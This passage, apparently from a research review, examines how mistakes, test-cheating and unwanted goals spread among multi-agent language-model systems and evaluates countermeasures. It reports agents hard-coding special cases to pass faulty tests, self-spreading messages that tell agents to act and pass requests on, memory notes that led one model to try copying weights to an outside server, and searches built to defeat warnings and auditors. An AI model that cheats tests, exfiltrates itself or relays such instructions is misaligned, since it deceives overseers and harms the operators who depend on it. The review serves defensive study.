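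The other is poor coordination. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and then left those agents out of later messages. This changed the team's proposal without changing any agent's opinion, so it isn't contagion. The closest case to deference was in a software team building a news recommender. One agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and another approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm. But reviewers in these teams often approved work after running only the existing tests, so the approving agent may not have noticed the conflict.

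These explanations come from reading transcripts, and the experiments didn't vary how much of the problem each agent saw. A direct test would give every agent the full brief while keeping its job narrow. If the ethics gap closed, the missing information would be the likely cause. A second version could block all messages between the specialists and have a program combine their work. If the gap remained, it could arise without the specialists influencing each other.

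The gap also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty in the consulting projects shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it almost disappeared in a software task about treating sepsis. In the news recommender task it stayed at 0.14. The two GPT models showed no general gap, although one scored low on ethics even when working alone, and the other struggled to follow the team's procedures. Splitting up a task therefore doesn't always make a group less ethical than a single agent.

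## Diversity, isolation and other countermeasures

A mistake, a cheat or a goal spreads through a group when one agent sees another's work, adopts something from it and passes it on. Similar agents may also share a mistake before they interact. Developers can intervene at each of these points, though most interventions also block some of the useful things that agents learn from one another.

### Making agents less alike

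A second opinion is worth more when it comes from an agent that makes different errors, because the group is then equivalent to a larger number of independent voters. The easiest ways to get variety are to run one model at a higher temperature or with several personas, but neither has helped much. In Ballestero's experiments, even at higher temperatures, copies of a model agreed with each other more than people did. Yao and colleagues' personas changed a Qwen pair's accuracy by less than two points.

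Agents can also lose this kind of variety once they start communicating. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among ten copies of a small Qwen, Llama or Ministral model. The agents conformed more when a higher temperature made their first answers more varied. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because agents that already agree have no differing answers to conform to.

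Mixing models from different families looks more promising. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of debate between small models, describes it as the most consistently positive factor in earlier research. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest effects in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. They had three Llama 3.1 70B agents debate hard mathematics problems, then replaced one agent with gpt-oss-120b.

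After first reading each other's work, agents in the all-Llama group changed 12% of their answers, and 89% of those changes ended in a wrong answer. Agents in the mixed group changed 42% of their answers, and only 35% of those changes ended in a wrong one. Changes to a wrong answer were slightly more common in the mixed group (15% of all answers, compared with 11%), but corrections were much more common (27%, compared with 1%). By the last round, the mixed group was right 71% of the time, compared with 42% for the all-Llama group.

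gpt-oss-120b may be better at mathematics, so these figures don't show that diversity caused the improvement. The mixed group's averages also seem to include gpt-oss-120b's own answers, which would raise accuracy even if the Llama agents learned nothing. With GPT-4.1 agents in place of Llama, the share of changes that ended in a wrong answer fell only from 74% to 59%. GPT-4.1 may have had less to learn from gpt-oss-120b, or the two models may be more alike, since OpenAI made both. A cleaner test would compare adding a peer from another family, no more accurate than the existing agents, with adding a more accurate peer from the same family.

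A peer that can correct a group can also mislead it. When Nilayam and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to argue for a wrong answer, 90% of the Llama agents' changes ended in a wrong answer and their final accuracy fell to 22%. The researchers calculate how likely a new peer must be to turn out hostile before adding it does more harm than good:

break-even probability = benefit of an honest peer / (benefit of an honest peer + harm from a hostile one)

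An honest peer lowers the share of changes that end in a wrong answer by 54 points, and a hostile one raises it by only 1, so the break-even probability that the peer is hostile is 98%. That figure is too optimistic, because the share was already 89% and had little room to rise. An honest peer raises final accuracy by 29 points and a hostile one lowers it by 20, which gives a break-even probability of 29/49, or 59%. An operator would still want the new peer in most circumstances, but the margin is much smaller.

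The mixed group also made fewer errors when a hostile agent was already present. Nilayam and colleagues took the questions that all the honest agents got right at first and counted how often at least one of those agents ended up wrong. This happened on 14% of questions in the all-Llama group and on 31% after one Llama agent turned hostile. Replacing one of the two remaining honest Llama agents with gpt-oss-120b cut the rate to 6%. Here too, the drop may just reflect that gpt-oss-120b, one of the two honest agents counted, is harder to fool.

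Other tests found no benefit from mixing models. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a large comparison of debate methods, teams of different models rarely beat the best team built from a single model. In two comparisons, the mixed team scored about 73% and 62%, within a percentage point of the best single-model team, while the worst single-model teams scored 64% and 29%. Mixing could therefore protect a developer who doesn't know which model is best from choosing a poor one. But a model much weaker than the rest could give them worse answers to read and add wrong votes.

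Debate can also narrow the range of ideas even when the debaters differ. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared creative work that mixed teams produced by debate with work chosen by a vote. In both comparisons, debate raised the quality score, for example from 79.2 to 85.6, but reduced the variety between sessions, from 3.41 to 3.29 in one and from 2.89 to 2.63 in the other. Assigning each agent a different "cognitive lens", or way of approaching the task, raised variety to 3.91 and 3.08 and lowered quality by at most about a point. Personas may therefore be more useful for open-ended work than for questions with one right answer.

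Agents that have read different files can help each other even if they are copies of one model. Using models from different companies may not prevent a shared mistake if they all read the same misleading document. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* notes that debate has succeeded most clearly when the participants know different things. But the agents have to share what they know and take each other's facts seriously, which most groups failed to do in Anthropic's hidden-profile tests.

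Mixing different models in a team does not reliably protect against inherited goals. When Das and colleagues passed one model's memory notes to another, they found 12 combinations of models and scenarios in which the second model took the unwanted action more often than it did after reading its own notes. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to copy the model's weights to an outside server in 1 of 8 runs with its own notes and in 5 of 8 with notes from the weaker GPT-5 Mini. But using models from different families does remove most of the hidden transmission that happens through training.

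### Keeping agents apart

An agent can't copy work it has never seen. The mildest form of isolation is to make every agent record an answer before it reads anyone else's. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students conformed far less after writing down their own judgement. For language models, the record would be useful even if the agents changed their minds afterwards. Suppose five agents split 3 to 2 at first, then all give the majority's answer. Someone who saw only the final answers would count five votes for it, but the record would show that two agents had reached a different conclusion on their own.

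Bertalanič and Fortuna tested a stricter form in which agents never saw each other's work. Each agent received its own previous answer and the same request to revise it as the debaters. Revising alone was at least as accurate as debating in every configuration, while debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Both groups had a second chance at the problem, so the comparison is fair. However, it covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the debaters had no roles or guidance.

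Partial isolation achieved much less. Conformity was already high when each agent saw two peers instead of all nine. This makes sense if agents respond to the share of visible peers that agree, as they did in De Marzo's populations. An agent that sees only two peers with the same answer sees unanimous agreement, even if several others disagree.

Developers can also limit which agents message each other. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the seeded agent message only one teammate, its belief rarely reached the others. This result probably overstates how well a sparse network prevents spread, because the researchers had selected their messages for success in a team where the seeded agent could write to everyone. When they later selected messages for surviving two transfers, some survived ten. A sparse network makes it harder to spread a goal, but someone who knows the layout can select messages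 to suit it.

Vaid compared clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, with random networks, where they seldom were. Every agent had six neighbours in both. Cheating reached 26% of agents in clustered networks and 34% in random ones, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference, so this one could easily be due to chance.

The direction is still plausible, because one visible cheat was often enough to make an agent cheat. Random links could therefore spread cheating quickly to new parts of the network, while in a cluster it would keep reaching agents that had already seen it. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that claims, by contrast, spread further in clusters, because agents tended to need several supporters before they believed one. A developer choosing a network layout would therefore have to know how many exposures an agent needs before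 it adopts the unwanted behaviour, which may differ between cheating and opinions.

### What isolation costs

Isolation stops agents from sharing useful information and solutions as well as errors. In a hidden-profile test, where each agent holds only part of the information needed to choose correctly, agents that never communicate will vote unanimously for the worse option. A team that can't share code will also solve the same problem many times over.

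In an invented example of the trade-off, a hundred agents work on similar tasks. Each has a 2% chance of discovering a useful fix and a 1% chance of discovering a cheat, and agents adopt whatever they find in their group's shared record. In a group of n agents, the chance that all of them end up with the fix is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that they all end up with the cheat is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Arrangement | Average share with the fix | Average share with the cheat |
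|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 2% | 1% |
| Ten groups of ten | 18% | 10% |
| One group of a hundred | 87% | 63% |
| One group of a hundred, with nine in ten cheats kept out of the record | 87% | 10% |

Splitting the agents into ten groups cuts the cheat from 63% to 10% but also cuts the fix from 87% to 18%. A check that keeps nine in ten cheats out of the record reduces the cheat about as much, and it doesn't reduce useful fixes unless it rejects them too. Isolation is attractive mainly when no such check exists, or when one bad entry could do so much damage that losing most of the good ones is acceptable.

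Real agents don't adopt everything they see, and a check this accurate may be hard to build. The example also assumes that fixes and cheats spread equally easily. In Vaid's experiments the cheat had an advantage, because honest code visibly failed the faulty test.

### Warnings against messages that spread themselves

A warning lets agents keep exchanging messages but tries to change how they respond to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to agents' standing instructions. It said that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of such an idea, and that agents should not comply with these requests. The four action messages then stopped spreading completely.

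The researchers next tried to defeat the warning. They ran an automated search that rewrote each message over 15 generations, using full transcripts of the failed attempts. They tested more than 150 versions on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond the first new agent. Some warned agents persuaded their infected partner to remove the message from its instruction file.

The warning probably works so well because it targets the request to be passed on, which these messages rely on to spread. A message without that request may escape notice, but the next agent then has little reason to repeat it. A more sophisticated attack might convince agents to ignore their standing instructions altogether, and the search didn't use known methods for doing that.

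Warning only some of the agents could be enough to stop an outbreak. In the earlier example with ten meetings, each infected agent infected about 1.7 others on average. Warning 40% of the agents would lower this to about 1, and warning more would make the message die out, assuming that warned agents never become infected and that agents meet at random. Including models that resist such messages without a warning, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, should have the same effect.

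The warning covers only a narrow kind of influence. In a few cases a warned agent carried out the requested action and refused only to pass the request on, so a message telling agents to delete files could still harm the first agent that reads it. The memory notes in Das's experiments could spread without a request to pass them on, and so can a cheat in a shared record. A warned agent might also reject useful requests, such as "use the new test server and tell the others". The experiment used only unwanted messages, so it didn't measure how often that would happen.

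### Warnings from teammates, and why timing matters

In Vaid's study, an honest agent warned its teammates during the work, posting in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade special cases. Among agents that could see an unlabelled cheat, this warning reduced the number that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the cheater instead posted a message endorsing the cheat, the amount of cheating did not change, perhaps because the message added nothing to what the code already showed.

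Repeating the warning also helped. In teams with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks of 256 agents, warnings from the planted honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent.

The same kind of warning was much less effective when the record showed the cheat as "accepted". After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. With the label, a teammate says that the rules forbid the cheat, but the agent can also see that the system that decides which code passes has already let it through. An agent that cares about passing has good reason to go by the system's decision.

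Vaid concludes that warnings should reach the team before the system accepts any work. The advice is sensible, but the experiment compared records with and without the "accepted" label and didn't vary whether the warning or the label came first. An early warning might stop working as soon as the label appears beside the cheat. An experimenter could test this by warning agents, letting them start work and only then adding the label.

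Even an early warning can come too late for agents that cheat in their first version of the code, and each of these agents adds another example of cheating to the record.

The biggest practical problem may be getting agents to give warnings. A quarter of the agents in the networks were designed to be honest, and in half of the networks these agents were made to post warnings. Agents rarely post warnings on their own. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, only two agents challenged the cheater in the team chat, although many reported the cheating to their user. A developer could have the harness post such reports to the team automatically, but this might also spread false alarms and descriptions of the cheat.

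### Reversing an acceptance

If the "accepted" label encourages copying, withdrawing it should help. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized. Because the line mentions both, the penalty may account for some of the drop. News of another company's fine strongly influenced the purchasing agents that Okamoto and colleagues studied.

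Even after the reversal, two-thirds of agents copied a cheat despite having information that it had led to a penalty. The cheat's code was still available and still passed the visible test.

Vaid therefore recommends that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A special case written for a visible test would usually fail on inputs the agent hasn't seen, so the system usually wouldn't record it as accepted. The hidden tests must be correct, and somebody has to write and maintain them. Agents would also still be tempted to write special cases, because an honest agent still can't pass the faulty visible test.

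### Prompts for independence and reflection

A developer can try to make the agent less suggestible instead of correcting the record. Weng and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on BenchForm, using models that are now old. They first replaced the standard "helpful assistant" instruction with personas meant to encourage independent thinking. The independence rate, which measures how well a model keeps its right answers among other agents, rose by about 11 points in both models, to 40.0% for Llama3-70B and 68.6% for Qwen2-72B.

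The personas also made both models less likely to follow peers that were right, so they blocked some useful corrections along with the harmful influence. Hussain and Nielbo later found the same trade-off when they asked newer models to reflect.

Weng and colleagues' other remedy was to ask the model to double-check its answer. This more than doubled Llama3-70B's independence rate, to 68.5%, and roughly halved its conformity both to peers it had reason to trust and to peers it had reason to doubt. But Qwen2-72B's conformity to trusted peers rose from 30.5% to 45.0%, because the model often switched to the majority's answer when it rechecked its own. The request doesn't specify which answer to doubt, so a model with five earlier rounds of accurate peers in its context could reasonably conclude that the mistake was its own.

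### Reminding agents of their instructions or their traits

Repeating an agent's standing instructions might prevent drift, since long conversations push them further back in its context. Chang and colleagues repeated the instructions before every move in their competitive games. They compared this with a method they call steering with implicit traits. Before the game, they gave the model questionnaires and noted every trait on which its answers matched at least 85% of the time. During the game, they repeated the instructions and added a statement reflecting one of those traits, such as the importance of treating people with kindness.

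The table shows the percentage-point change in agreement with Machiavellian statements for a player that faced one considerate and one malicious opponent.

| Model | No reminder | Instructions repeated | Instructions and traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −8 | +7 | −19 |

Repeating the instructions made the drift worse in all four models, though only slightly in gpt-oss-120b. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model's cooperative habits aren't part of its instructions, so repeating the instructions does nothing to preserve them. Another, simpler reason is that the instructions described the player as "a competitive game player", so each repetition was another instruction to compete. Repeating instructions to be honest might well have reduced the drift.

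Adding the traits gave better results than repetition alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. Some drift remained, and Llama's agreement that the ends justify the means still rose by 20 points. The bigger problem is that the reminders came from the same collection of questionnaires that measured the drift. A player with "treat other people with kindness and respect" in its context will naturally agree with similar statements. The scores don't measure whether it also betrays its opponents less often.

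The method can also preserve only the traits a model already has. If a model started with a strong tendency to manipulate, the method would identify that as a core trait and reinforce it.

### Controlling what agents pass on

The last chance to stop an unwanted goal from spreading is when an agent writes it down for others. Das and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read every memory note before the system stored it and discard any that looked malicious. They also tried removing the memory tool but keeping files between sessions. Across the same 156 combinations of model and scenario, the second agent took the unwanted action in 71% of runs without a defence, 34% with Claude's screening and 11% without the memory tool.

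The auditor was better at stopping obvious harm. It reduced the rate from 48% to 14% in scenarios with clearly harmful goals, and from 68% to 40% in scenarios where the action was wrong only in its context. The auditor saw only the text of the note. A note that says to delete a folder because it is a security risk looks like good advice, unless the reader knows that the folder holds the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

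An agent that keeps trying can also get past an imperfect filter. Without the auditor, the average model succeeded at least once in eight runs in about 16 of the 20 scenarios. With the auditor, it still did so in about 12. A full assessment of the auditor would also need to count how many honest notes it would discard, which these success rates don't measure.

Removing the memory tool worked better, largely because the next agent had to find the right file by itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the goal to a file in all 20 scenarios, but its successor acted on it in only 6. The goal never transferred between Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Between Gemini 3.6 Flash agents, it still transferred in all but one of the scenarios where it had transferred with memory. The overall rate of 11% may be too low, because the researchers had tuned the first agent's instructions for memory and didn't look for instructions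 that worked better with files. Agents on long jobs also need notes, so few developers could realistically block every place where an agent might write one.

Das and colleagues suggest checking an agent's actions instead of the notes it reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to commit changes to a code repository, and the agent is about to delete an unrelated folder because of an old note. A permission system could check whether anything in the current task justifies the deletion, without having to determine whether the note was malicious. This remains a proposal, and it would slow down agents that have legitimate reasons to act on what earlier agents learned.

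A narrower option is to protect the file that the harness adds to an agent's standing instructions. Infected agents in the mind virus experiments spread a message much more often if they had stored it in that file rather than an ordinary one. Making the file read-only might therefore slow the spread, but it would also stop agents from updating it with useful lessons. The agents that chose an ordinary file may have been less convinced by the message from the start, so its location may explain only part of the difference.

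### Cleaning up afterwards

The obvious remedy for a bad entry in a shared record is to delete it. Vaid has not tested this for cheats, but in the same study, about 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had judged, compared with 6% of agents that saw neither a cheat nor any sign that cheating was accepted. Deleting rejected cheats before other agents read them might prevent most of that difference.

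Deletion is harder once other agents have read the entry, because an operator has to find the copies as well as the source. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that the operator would have to reset most infected agents at once, or the remaining ones could reinfect the rest. In De Marzo's populations, removing the stubborn agents didn't bring back the old opinion.

Deleting an entry also leaves in place the reason it was useful. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store in early July, the agents' messages disappeared, but the impossible tasks remained and agents soon built a new board. Repairing a faulty test or withdrawing a task that can't be solved would remove the incentive. Before deleting anything, an operator should save a copy where agents can't read it, since investigators need to know who saw what.

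The table summarises the measures by the step they interrupt.

| Measure | Step interrupted | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature or personas | Similarity before contact | More varied creative work in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* | Bertalanič and Fortuna saw more conformity at a higher temperature |
| Different model families | Similarity before contact | Wrong changes fell from 89% to 35% (Nilayam and colleagues) | Rarely beat the best single-model team in *M3MAD-Bench* |
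| Different information | Similarity before contact | Debate's clearest successes, according to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* | Groups often fail to pool what they know |
| Revising alone | Exposure | At least as accurate as debate, with fewer tokens (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | Agents lose facts and methods that only one of them has |
| Sparse or clustered networks | Exposure | Belief rarely passed the first teammate (Papadopoulos and colleagues); cheating at 26% against 34% (Vaid) | The second difference may be chance, and claims can spread further in clusters |
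| Warning in standing instructions | Adoption | No message spread beyond the first new agent (Papadopoulos and colleagues) | Covers only messages that ask agents to pass them on |
| Warning from a teammate | Adoption | Cheating at 12% against 30% in networks (Vaid) | 82% still cheated when the record had accepted the cheat |
| Reversing an acceptance | Adoption | Copying fell from 96% to 68% (Vaid) | Most agents still copied |
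| Independent persona | Adoption | Independence rose by about 11 points in two models (Weng and colleagues) | Models also followed correct peers less |
| Request to double-check | Adoption | Llama3-70B's independence rose from 29% to 69% (Weng and colleagues) | Qwen2-72B conformed more to trusted peers |
| Repeating instructions | Adoption | No benefit in competitive games (Chang and colleagues) | Drift often grew |
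| Reminders of traits | Adoption | Better than repetition in 33 of 40 comparisons (Chang and colleagues) | Reminders and test came from the same questionnaires |
| Memory auditor | Passing on | Unwanted actions fell from 71% to 34% (Das and colleagues) | Misses notes that look like ordinary advice |
| No memory tool | Passing on | Unwanted actions fell from 71% to 11% (Das and colleagues) | Agents write to files instead, and useful notes are lost |
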